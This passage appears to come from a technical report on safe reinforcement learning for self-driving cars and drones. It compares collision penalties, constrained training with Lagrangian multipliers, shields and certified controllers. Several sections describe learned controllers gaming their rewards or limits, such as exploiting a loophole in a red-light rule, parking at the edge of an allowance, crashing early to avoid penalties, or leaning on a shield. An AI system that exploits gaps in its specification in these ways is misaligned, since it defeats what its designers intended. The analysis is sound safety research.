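| The car drives on and can collect more penalties | +0.25 if it arrives | None, if a car never has more than one collision and still arrives |
| The run ends, without a penalty | 0 | 100% |

Ending the run with a penalty is simple and makes a crash clearly worse than standing still. But if driving itself loses points, ending the run can reward an early crash, as on the ring road in SUMO.

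Halting the car is closest to what happens on a real road, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. But it makes training harder for the other cars, which have to learn to drive around the wreck.

Cornelisse and colleagues let the car drive on, which gives it more varied experience. They warn that this rule can teach cars to freeze, much as a beginner drone learns to hover, because a car that moves at random hits a road edge far more often than it reaches a goal. Their remedy is to keep the car's actions more random early in training, so that it reaches enough goals by accident to learn that driving can earn a reward.

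Removing the penalty entirely avoids this trap. An untrained controller's score then never falls below zero, so the controller has no reason to avoid moving, and its first accidental arrivals at the goal stand out. The method relies on those accidents, which are likely in a nine-second scene with a goal nearby but would hardly ever happen on a 10 km route. The method also fails if the designers subtract points for time. At 0.01 points per step, standing still for 91 steps would lose 0.91 points, while crashing on the first step would lose 0.01.

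Cornelisse and colleagues describe these effects from experience and don't publish scores for cars trained under each rule. Their account fits the arithmetic, but a direct comparison would be useful and would only require training the same cars several times.

On the arithmetic alone, no single collision rule suits both a beginner and a finished controller. Ending the run without a penalty makes it easy to start learning, but it scores a crash the same as staying parked. Knox and colleagues propose raising the collision penalty gradually from zero to a realistic level, which could keep early learning easy and still make a crash worse than parking by the end.

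### Events that nobody listed

All these repairs work only for unsafe events that the designer has already thought of. The Tartu reward, for example, had no term for giving way to pedestrians, and the car sometimes drove over a crosswalk in front of them. A larger collision penalty would have made little difference when the car passed without touching anyone, and a better-placed red-light trigger would not have affected this behavior at all.

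Knox and colleagues list many things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Some of these are hard to put into a formula even when designers remember them. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, lost time or prison, and a reward must combine these into a single number. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, as governments already do for some risks. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A common unit makes the listed items easier to weigh against each other, but it doesn't help designers notice what they left out.

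A penalty for any effect on the surroundings would cover some of the gaps. Knox and colleagues point out that it shares potential problems with reward shaping, because it also discourages a kind of behaviour instead of measuring an outcome. It would penalise a car more for pulling over for an ambulance than for carrying on in its lane, because pulling over changes the surrounding traffic more.

The checks can help designers find an event the penalty leaves out. If a car that waits for a pedestrian scores the same as one that cuts across in front, the penalty is clearly missing something. But someone has to think of the pedestrian before they can make that comparison.

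## Do constraints on training solve the problem?

With a constraint, designers don't have to guess how large a penalty should be. They set how much of an unsafe event they will accept, and the training program searches for a penalty that keeps the controller within that limit. But designers still have to define the event, and a constraint doesn't stop a controller from exploiting a gap in the definition. A controller that gets more reward near a forbidden zone will also still operate at the zone's edge.

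### A limit instead of a weight

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the simulator produces a reward for the task and, separately, a cost for unsafe events. Training then looks for the controller π that solves

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Here J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit the designers choose. They can add further costs, each with its own limit.

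OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designers fix the fine before training and the pay per trip is high enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level.

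Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to do this, the Lagrangian method. It combines the reward and the cost into one score,

J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d),

in which the multiplier λ acts as a penalty weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the controller for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost.
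2. Measure the cost that the controller now incurs.
3. Change λ in proportion to J_c − d, so that it rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops below zero.

### The camera drone with a limit

Suppose the camera drone's designers allow it to spend 1% of its time inside the restricted zone. If wind moves the drone with a standard deviation of 2 m, it reaches this limit when it hovers an average of 4.65 m outside the boundary. It hovers there because it would earn less anywhere farther out. The multiplier that makes this position best is about 7.5 points per second inside the zone.

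The program can find that value without knowing anything about the wind. In this example λ starts at 2, and each round adds 100 times the excess share of time:

| Round | λ | Best margin | Time inside | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.3 m | 4.8% | +3.8 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 4.4 m | 1.3% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 4.5 m | 1.3% | +0.3 |
| Eventually | 7.5 | 4.65 m | 1.0% | 0 |

The multiplier also falls if the drone is safer than required. At λ = 20, the drone would hover at 5.4 m and spend only 0.3% of its time inside, so the program would lower λ and the drone would move closer again. The method therefore pushes a controller to use its whole allowance whenever doing so earns reward.

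Designers can judge more easily whether 1% of the time is acceptable than whether 7.5 points is. But the drone is still about 25 m closer than they wanted, and tightening the limit to one second in a million would move it only to 9.5 m. To express what they want, the designers have to write the constraint as "at least 30 m away", so that the cost starts at that distance. If they then allow the drone to be closer than 30 m for 1% of the time, it hovers at 34.65 m. λ is again 7.5, because only the distance at which the cost starts has changed.

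A constraint is more helpful for the drone that has to fly through a narrow gap. With 100 points for arriving and a crash penalty of 10,000, that drone scored better by hovering than by flying at a 2% crash risk, even if its designers accepted the risk. Suppose they drop the penalty and limit crashes to 2% of runs. A skilled drone that crashes in 2% of its flights then averages 98 points by flying and zero by hovering, so it flies. However, the limit applies to the average over all runs, so a less skilled drone that crashes in 4% of its flights can meet it by flying in only half of its runs.

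### What does the limit apply to?

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, describes several limits that designers can set: on the average cost, on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some level, on the average cost of the worst runs, or on the expected cost in each state.

Two hypothetical controllers show how much the choice matters. Each run lasts 1,000 steps. Controller A spends 25 steps of every run in a hazard. Controller B stays out of the hazard in 39 of 40 runs and spends the entire remaining run in it.

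| Limit | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| At most 25 unsafe steps per run on average | 25, meets it | 25, meets it |
| At most 5% of runs with any unsafe step | 100%, breaks it | 2.5%, meets it |
| At most 100 unsafe steps on average in the worst 5% of runs | 25, meets it | 500, breaks it |
| No unsafe step at all | Breaks it | Breaks it |

An average limit therefore permits rare, severe failures as long as the other runs are clean. The camera drone could meet a limit of 1% of its time over the restricted zone if gusts blew it there briefly every hour, or if it spent one whole hour there after 99 hours outside. Limiting the share of runs with any violation doesn't fix this, because a brief slip counts the same as a long stay. In Safety Gym, the default cost is 1 for any unsafe step, whether the robot touches a fragile vase or runs into a moving object.

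*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses *Feasible Actor Critic* as a comparison for driving. This training method replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state. The expected future cost then has to stay under the limit from each state, so a car can't make up for a dangerous junction by driving safely on an empty road. This is stricter than limiting the run's average, but the limit still applies to an expected cost, so it can allow a small chance of a severe crash.

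Another approach gives the controller its remaining allowance as an input. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind by Sootla and others, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the allowance is gone. With an allowance of 25 unsafe steps, Controller B's disastrous run would break the limit, and so would a thousand small slips spread over a thousand steps. The newer paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which suits its mathematical analysis but limits only the long-run average.

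### What trained robots did

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues tested a simple point that turns and moves, a small car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged walker. They trained each robot on six tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps on average per 1,000-step episode, and repeated every training run three times. They ran two algorithms, PPO and TRPO, both with and without the Lagrangian method. A third, CPO, calculates a new penalty weight at every update.

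These are the averages over all 18 tasks, as a share of what PPO reached without a constraint:

| Training method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian method removed nearly all the excess cost, but the robots lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of their reward. Some loss is unavoidable, since a robot that drives around hazards reaches fewer goals. The four-legged robot had learned to walk and reach goals without a constraint, but with one it earned only 0% and 5% of the reference reward under the two algorithms. A reward near zero means it made little progress on its tasks, but these averages don't show whether it stood still.

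Ray and colleagues' figures also can't show whether the robots used up their allowance of unsafe steps. They say that the constrained methods held costs at the desired level, which is what the falling multiplier should produce. But the cost column in their table counts only what exceeds the limit at the end of training, so a robot that took 24 of its 25 allowed unsafe steps gets the same score as one that took none. The paper also reports the average of all unsafe steps over training, but that figure mixes the finished robot's behaviour with its early mistakes. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient* reports that standard methods often stop short of the limit.

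The Safety Gym experiments compare constraints with no safety penalty at all. Roy and colleagues looked at fixed penalties too, for characters in video games. Their simulated character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination:

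| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The character ignored the requirements when the weights were too low and neglected the goal when they were too high. With the Lagrangian method, the designers didn't have to search for the right weights because they could enter the percentages directly. The method met each requirement when Roy and colleagues imposed them one at a time.

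With five requirements imposed at once, the character met all of them but failed to reach its goal. It had found a safe routine that it couldn't improve without temporarily breaking a limit, much like the drone that hovers because its early attempts end in crashes. Adding a constraint that the character reach its goal in 99% of runs fixed this, and it then met the requirements and completed the task. It learned fastest when raising the weight of the new constraint also raised the weight of the ordinary reward.

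The comparison with fixed penalties is somewhat uneven. The fixed-weight runs lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five constraints lasted 10 million. The fixed-weight runs also had no counterpart to the success constraint, and the Lagrangian method failed too when that constraint was removed. The result is good evidence that guessing several weights at once is hard, but it doesn't establish that constraints would beat carefully tuned penalties on a vehicle.

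Roy and colleagues also measure each cost as a share of steps, so an early crash doesn't by itself lower the measured rate. A car that is unsafe in 5% of its steps has the same rate whether it crashes after 100 steps or drives for 1,000. During training, though, λ is still deducted at each unsafe step, so a car could gain by ending the run if continuing would likely bring many more deductions.

### Multipliers that overshoot

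The camera drone's multiplier, λ, settled smoothly because it started near the right value. If λ had started at zero, the drone would have flown to the building and spent all its time inside the zone. With the same adjustment rule, λ would have jumped to 99 in one round. The drone would then have hovered at 6.5 m, well within its limit, and λ would have fallen by less than 1 point per round, taking more than a hundred rounds to reach about 10.

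Learned vehicle controllers have similar problems. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured how much of its training PPO spent over the limit on three simulated vehicle tasks. It compared the standard method with two from control engineering, PID and ADRC. Unlike the standard method, PID also reacts to the current excess and how fast it is changing, while ADRC estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

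| Task | Standard Lagrangian | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |

The figures vary a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points, but ADRC has the lowest average in all three tasks. Violations during simulated training harm nobody, but they still matter because, if the cost keeps swinging around the limit, the finished controller's safety depends on when the developers stop training.

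*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) found such swings in driving. The team trained controllers to change lanes, overtake and cross intersections, and compared their own method with two Lagrangian ones. Both Lagrangian controllers oscillated in how well they followed the planned path and in how often they were unsafe. They were also unstable in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which connect a real vehicle to a simulation. The paper attributes this to violations making λ grow quickly, because a large λ makes each adjustment to the controller too big. This is plausible, but the team trained every controller from a single random seed, so some of the difference between methods could be chance.

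An impossible limit is worse, because λ never stops growing. Roy and colleagues required their character never to touch the ground, which it couldn't avoid, and replaced this with an achievable limit after 7.5 million steps. By then, performance under the standard method had collapsed. Training stayed stable when they rescaled the multipliers so that all the weights, including the task's, added up to 1. The camera drone would face the same problem with a limit of zero, because normally distributed wind gives even a very distant drone a tiny chance of entering the zone.

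### When is a fixed penalty just as good?

If the designers allow no failures, a large enough fixed penalty can replace a constraint. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves this for systems without random disturbances, assuming that failure happens within some maximum time once it becomes unavoidable. Above a certain finite penalty, every best controller avoids failure wherever it can and achieves as much reward as the best safe controller, and raising the penalty further does not change this.

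The penalty has to grow quickly with the delay before failure. One of their examples is a robot on a shelf that loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, earns 1 point per second while falling off the near end, and receives the penalty when it hits the floor. With a shelf 1 unit long, a speed of 0.2 units per second and rewards that shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every second of delay, their formula gives:

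| Duration of the fall | Smallest penalty that keeps the robot on the shelf |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 4.4 |
| 3 seconds | 39 |
| 5 seconds | 295 |

Massiani and colleagues therefore suggest penalising the earliest sign that failure is unavoidable. A car that enters a bend too fast to stay on the road would be penalised at the entrance, before it hits the barrier.

The proof doesn't cover the camera drone, because a gust is always possible. It doesn't cover the approximation errors of neural networks either, and Massiani and colleagues leave that question open. Untrained controllers can also respond to a large penalty by staying still, even if the best controller would drive.

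Fixed penalties become less reliable when designers allow some risk. In another example from the same paper, a controller chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one that earns a reward and then fails. The limit allows it to take the risk 10% of the time. If the penalty is below 10 points, the best controller always takes the risk, and above 10 points it never does. At exactly 10, all choices score the same, so the penalty doesn't keep the controller to the 10% limit.

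The camera drone avoids this problem at a 1% limit because it can adjust its distance gradually, and a single position scores best at λ = 7.5. It doesn't avoid the problem at limits between about 8% and 100%. When λ passes about 1.4, the best position jumps from the building, where the drone is always inside the boundary, to 2.9 m outside the boundary, where it is inside about 8% of the time. No fixed λ makes spending 50% of the time inside the single best choice. Under a 50% limit, the drone would earn the most reward by spending about 46% of its time at the building and the rest 2.9 m outside the boundary, ignoring the trips between them.

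Whether a penalty can enforce a limit exactly also depends on its shape. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a penalty on the excess over a limit can do so at a finite weight if it starts abruptly and some further conditions hold. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally needs an infinite weight. For the camera drone, a weight of 1,000 on the square of the excess share would leave it inside 1.3% of the time instead of 1%, and a weight of 10,000 would leave it inside 1.04% of the time. Very large weights also make training noisier and can make the controller too cautious.

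*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple task for which no fixed weighting is enough. The task can be pictured as a drone patrolling two sites from a base. From the base it can fly to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task.

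Now suppose that the drone earns 1 point per step at the base and λ points per step at either site:

| λ | What scores best |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Returning to base after every visit, which leaves only half the time for the two sites |
| Above 1 | Staying at one site for good |
| Exactly 1 | Everything scores the same |

Unequal weights don't help, because the drone then ignores the site with the lower weight. The Lagrangian method has the same problem, since at any moment it trains on only one set of weights. When training stops, the controller suits only the weights in use at that point.

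Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep adjusting the multipliers while the vehicle operates and give them to the controller as inputs. When the patrol drone neglects a site, that site's multiplier rises until the drone goes there. The researchers prove that the controller meets the limits over the long run and earns close to the best possible reward, provided that some controller can meet the limits by some margin.

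After a long safe stretch, the multiplier may fall to zero, and the controller then incurs no penalty for the unsafe event until enough new violations raise the multiplier again. The average would be correct, but a car could drive more dangerously after a period of safe driving, which few people would want.

### Limits on the wrong event

A controller can meet a limit and still do worse by the intent. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) shows this with a simulated toy car that learned by copying an expert driver. The expert sometimes braked hard for pedestrians, and the designers wanted to limit acceleration, which includes braking:

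| Driver | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
| Limit on acceleration only | 31% |
| Limits on acceleration and pedestrian safety, weighted equally | 14% |
| Both limits, ranked by priority | 0% |

The car with only an acceleration limit stayed within it, but hit more pedestrians because it couldn't brake hard enough. At 10 m/s, a car needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², but almost 17 metres at 3 m/s². When two limits conflict, weighting them equally leads to a compromise that breaks both. Ranking them requires the designers to decide in advance which one the car may break. The car learned by copying an expert, with no task reward, so this isn't reward hacking, but a car trained on rewards could face the same conflict.

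The cost formula can also assign no risk to passing close to a hazard. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a simulated car on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. Their Lagrangian method limits a risk cost based on the probability and severity of collisions, while the ordinary reward keeps fixed penalties of 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. They report lower risk than their baselines. But their formula sets the collision probability to zero whenever the car's outline wouldn't overlap the other road user's predicted position, even if that prediction is very uncertain.

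The formula can therefore assign zero collision risk to a planned path that passes just beside a cyclist. Like the camera drone, a car could get more reward by passing close than by slowing down or swerving wide. Another part of the cost measures severity regardless of probability and may discourage this. Li and Okhrin also found that the cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, so they replayed high-risk moments more often during training.

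A constraint would do even less about the red-light loophole in Tartu. If Sisask and colleagues had limited red-light violations to one per hundred lights, a car could drive round the end of the line any number of times and still meet the limit, because doing so records no violation. With the count below the limit, the multiplier would fall, reducing the penalty for crossing the line too. The car could end up driving round the line at most red lights and crossing it at others, up to the limit.

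Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that separating the two still helps. Designers could reuse a rule such as "do not strike a person" across many tasks, and they could learn costs from human judgments instead of writing them by hand. Both proposals are reasonable, but Ray and colleagues present the benefits as conjectures, and their experiments used hand-written costs.

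## Does a shield that overrides unsafe actions solve it?

A shield can stop a controller from breaking a safety rule, even when breaking it would earn more reward. It checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a violation. This makes it stricter than a constraint on training, which only steers the controller towards a limit. But a shield enforces only its own rule, so the controller can still behave badly in ways the rule allows. It also depends on a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and can fail if that model is wrong.

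### A shield computed from a rule

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the shield before training starts. They begin with a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. A simple example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a formula that means "at every step, no collision". They also need a simplified model of the surroundings, which lists everything that could happen after each action. The method then has three steps:

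1. Combine the rule and the model into a game. In each turn the surroundings make any move that the model allows, and the vehicle picks an action.
2. Find every situation from which the vehicle can keep to the rule indefinitely, whatever the surroundings do.
3. While the vehicle is running, block any action that could take it out of those situations.

The second step makes the shield act early. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must intervene while the car is still on safe ground. The paper gives the similar example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once open, has to stay open for three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres, so the shield prevents the controller from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

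The shield guarantees that the vehicle never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, but only if the surroundings behave as the model allows and the sensor readings are correct. If the tank's valve actually let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could cause an overflow. The method counts any event outside the model as a win for the vehicle, so the shield enforces nothing after that point.

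Alshiekh and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that had to drive clockwise around a block. Building the shield took two seconds and required only a model of which walls were within 60 pixels of the car. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. Such coarse models are common because the computation needed to build a shield grows exponentially with the number of situations in the model.

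### A limit on the speed of approach

A control barrier function does a similar job for vehicles that move continuously. It is a number, h, that is positive in the permitted region and zero at its boundary. For a drone near a geofence, a virtual fence on a map, h could be the distance d to the fence. A filter then limits how fast h can shrink:

speed towards the fence ≤ k × d

With k at 0.5 per second, the drone may approach the fence at up to 2 m/s from 4 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away. The permitted speed reaches zero at the fence, so the drone never crosses it.

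If the controller proposes a faster approach, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed action. Suppose the drone is 4 metres from the fence and the controller proposes 8 m/s towards it and 3 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the fence to 2 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, so the drone keeps moving along the fence while its approach slows.

This simple version assumes that the drone can change speed as quickly as the rule requires. The deceleration needed is k² × d, which is 5 m/s² at 20 metres. A drone that can brake at only 4 m/s² could not comply, so h has to account for braking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) says a suitable function is hard to find, especially when obstacles move. The guarantee also requires correct equations of motion and measurements with a known maximum error. If wind can push the drone,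 the designers have to assume a maximum wind strength.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses a filter that plans ahead instead. The filter accepts an action only if the drone could follow it with a sequence of moves that ends in a state where the drone can remain safe. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as possible to allow such a sequence. This method automatically accounts for braking limits, but it needs more computing in flight and a bound on how far the real drone can depart from the model. The filter also has to plan further ahead than the tenth of a second that the emergency brake on the SUMO ring road checked.

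### Choosing only among certified controllers

A third design makes overrides unnecessary by limiting what the learned controller can choose. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that selects one of 81 conventional flight controllers every tenth of a second, rather than setting the drone's motors directly. The 81 controllers differ in how strongly they correct errors.

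Before training, the team found a single measure of error that works for all 81:

V(z) = zᵀPz

Here z lists 14 errors, including how far the drone is from its planned position and speed, and the matrix P determines how much each one counts. If V reaches a certain limit, each of the 81 controllers stops it from rising further. Because they share the same V, the drone can switch between them at any moment without crossing the limit. Even choosing controllers at random is safe in this sense, so the written reward contains no safety penalty.

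An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), used a separate measure for each controller. This is weaker because controllers that are stable individually can become unstable when a drone switches between them. The paper also kept large penalties for violations in its reward.

The guarantee with the shared measure assumes that the model matches the drone exactly, the motors never reach their limits and measurements arrive without delay. It also covers only deviations from the planned path, so a drone that perfectly follows a path through a restricted zone can still satisfy the certificate.

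### A metre from the fence

A geofence shield has to start braking early enough for the drone to stop. The distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², this gives:

| Speed towards the fence | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 20.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 9.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 4.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.9 m |
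| 0.5 m/s | 0.13 m |

A correct shield for "do not enter" therefore stops a fast drone far from the fence but lets a slow one come within a metre and hover there. The camera drone would have a strong incentive to do this, because the rule doesn't include the 30-metre margin its designers wanted.

In wind, the shield would keep the drone somewhat farther from the fence. Because wind modelled with a bell curve has no maximum, the designers have to choose the largest displacement the shield will allow for. Suppose they choose 6 metres, three times the standard deviation of the drone's position. The drone could then hover 6 metres from the fence, and gusts would still carry it over the fence about 0.13% of the time. A penalty of 100 points per second produced nearly the same margin, 6.5 metres.

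A filter that returns the nearest allowed action also tends to keep a vehicle at the safety limit. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly leave their simulated drone with very few safe actions. They cite an argument by Fisac and others for choosing the action that moves the vehicle farthest from danger when conditions are uncertain.

Errors in the model matter more at high speed. If the shield brakes at the last possible moment, these errors would carry the drone past the fence by:

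| Error in the shield's assumptions | At 12 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The reaction takes 0.4 s, not 0.2 s | 2.4 m | 0.4 m |
| The drone brakes at 3 m/s², not 4 m/s² | 6.0 m | 0.2 m |
| The fence is 2 m closer than measured | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

With the weaker brakes, the faster drone would still be moving at 6 m/s when it crossed the fence.

The camera drone's designers could again move the boundary 30 metres out, and as long as the shield worked, the drone wouldn't cross it for any reward. But the shield would close the strip in between for every purpose, including emergency landings, unless the designers wrote an exception.

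### Which action gets the credit?

When a shield replaces an action during training, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit with the result. Krasowski and colleagues compared four such rules on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at one point despite disturbances. They tested two shields, one that replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one and one that used the nearest safe action. They used five training algorithms and repeated each training run ten times.

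| What the training program records | Result |
|---|---|
| The proposed action and the reward that followed | Much worse with the nearest safe action than with a random one |
| The proposed action, with a penalty for the intervention | Highest reward and fewest interventions with both shields |
| The action that the drone carried out | Better with the nearest safe action, worse with a random one |
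| Both the penalised proposal and the action carried out | Better with the nearest safe action, worse with a random one |

Some algorithms, such as PPO, assume that the controller chose the actions they learn from. Recording the executed action violates this assumption when the shield overrides the controller, even though it sounds like the most accurate option. A random replacement can be very different from anything the controller would have chosen, which may be why it harmed training more.

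*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with crediting the proposed action. Several unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action. At 4 metres from the geofence, proposals of 5, 8 and 12 m/s all become 2 m/s and earn the same reward, so the controller gets no sign that 5 m/s was closer to acceptable.

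Their remedy is to blend the proposed action with a safe one before the vehicle reaches the limit:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ on the safe action rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the safe action is to hover and λ is 0.75, proposals of 8 and 12 m/s become 2 and 3 m/s, so they remain distinguishable in training. The formula for λ is designed to keep the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen level. This is weaker than ruling out unsafe actions, but the design can still include abrupt overrides as a backup.

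Penalising interventions gives the controller a clearer signal, but it also brings back a safety penalty, now triggered by the shield. Suppose arriving earns 20 points and each intervention loses 1. A controller early in training that sets off the shield 30 times on the way scores −10, so it does better by staying where it is. Krasowski and colleagues warn that reward hacking could make such a penalty fail in other tasks, even though it worked well in theirs.

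An experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues had a less favourable result. Their simulated robot had to visit two regions of a grid without hitting walls or another moving robot. It could submit up to three actions in order of preference, and the shield chose the first safe one. Only the version with three choices and no penalty found the best route. The results may differ because hovering steadily rarely needs an intervention, while the best route across the grid may have passed close to the other robot.

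### What happens when the shield is off?

A controller can come to rely on its shield. For example, two drones might fly to a point beside the geofence. The first slows down in time, while the second proposes full speed all the way and the shield brakes for it. If their flights are identical and training doesn't penalise interventions, they get the same score. As Alshiekh and colleagues note, the second controller never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. Without the shield, it would cross the fence at full speed.

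Whether this is gaming depends on what the designers intended. If they only wanted the drone to stay outside the fence, the second drone does that as well as the first, as long as the shield works. If they wanted the shield as a backup for a careful controller, the second drone meets both conditions of the two-part test, because it scores the same as the first but leaves the vehicle with one layer of protection instead of two.

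Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues consider a controller's reliance on the filter harmless if the filter stays on. For cases where it might not, they suggest a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the proposed and corrected actions. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained controller has stopped proposing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues would keep the shield on after training.

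Adding a shield only after training causes a different problem. The controller keeps proposing actions that the shield rejects, and the vehicle jerks back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues demonstrated this on a real Crazyflie drone. A controller trained without the shield followed its path poorly when the shield was switched on. A controller trained with the shield and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately.

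They also report that training with the filter needs less practice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024), which also used a real Crazyflie, describes training with a filter as slower. Both could be right, because a filter that prevents crashes can reduce the number of attempts while adding a calculation to every step.

### Safe but stuck

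A shield can keep a vehicle safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one permitted action, but that action may be to stay put.

Suppose a drone's goal is directly behind a long wall, and its controller always proposes flying straight towards the goal. A barrier-function filter slows the drone as it nears the wall. The nearest allowed action has no sideways component, so the drone stops at the wall and stays there, which is called a deadlock. Training with the filter rewards learning the detour, since the drone never reaches the goal while it is stuck. But, like the beginner drone at the gap, the controller is unlikely to find the detour by chance.

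Two vehicles can also block each other. If each car's shield keeps it from entering a junction while another car might enter, two cars that arrive together will both wait indefinitely, even though each shield has enforced its rule correctly.

An overly cautious shield can have the same effect as an excessive penalty. A drone half a metre wide has 25 cm to spare on each side when it flies through the middle of a 1-metre gap. If the shield allows for 20 cm of position error and 10 cm of drift from wind, it requires 30 cm on each side and blocks every attempt. A skilled controller might get through 98% of the time, and the designers might accept the remaining risk, but the shield doesn't weigh that risk against the value of arriving. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious shield could leave a vehicle "standing still at the side of the road forever".

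In the drone tests, caution reduced reward very little. With a penalty for interventions, the shielded controllers even earned more reward than the average unshielded one. However, the drone only had to hover near the middle of its permitted region, so the safest behaviour also earned the most reward. A task that requires passing close to a hazard would be a harder test.

### Tests from 2026

The multicopter study with the shared error measure gives more recent figures, all from simulation. The drone had to move just over a metre, arrive within 3.66 seconds and then hover. Tsai and colleagues counted a flight as safe if the drone stayed at least 15 cm above the ground, strayed no more than 6 metres sideways and tilted no more than about 60 degrees. They compared the certified set of 81 controllers with another set of 81 that were stable individually but for which they found no shared measure:

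| Condition | Certified set: safe | Certified set: on time | Uncertified set: safe | Uncertified set: on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone differs from the model | 100% | 22.5% | 100% | 6.5% |
| Measurements 60 ms late | 100% | 100% | 2% | 81.5% |
| Model error, delay, sensor noise and wind of 1.5 m/s | 100% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

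The certified drone often missed its deadline, but certification doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the drone differed from the model, the uncertified set of controllers was late even more often. In the wind, a single fixed controller from the certified set was on time in every flight, so the missed deadlines there came from the learned choices between controllers.

The delay result may not be due to certification, because the uncertified set covers a wider range of settings, including more aggressive controllers, which usually tolerate delay less well. Comparing equally aggressive sets would isolate the effect of the certificate. The certificate itself doesn't cover delay, and no controller in the study remained safe at a delay of 100 milliseconds.

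The group's earlier paper tested whether safety depends on what the controller has learned. It compared 40 simulated flights using the trained controller, 40 using random choices from its list of stable controllers, and flights using two mixtures of these approaches. None of the flights was unsafe. The random version switched controllers an average of 987 times per flight, compared with 27 for the trained one, and earned a lower reward. This supports the claim that safety came from the list, although 40 flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

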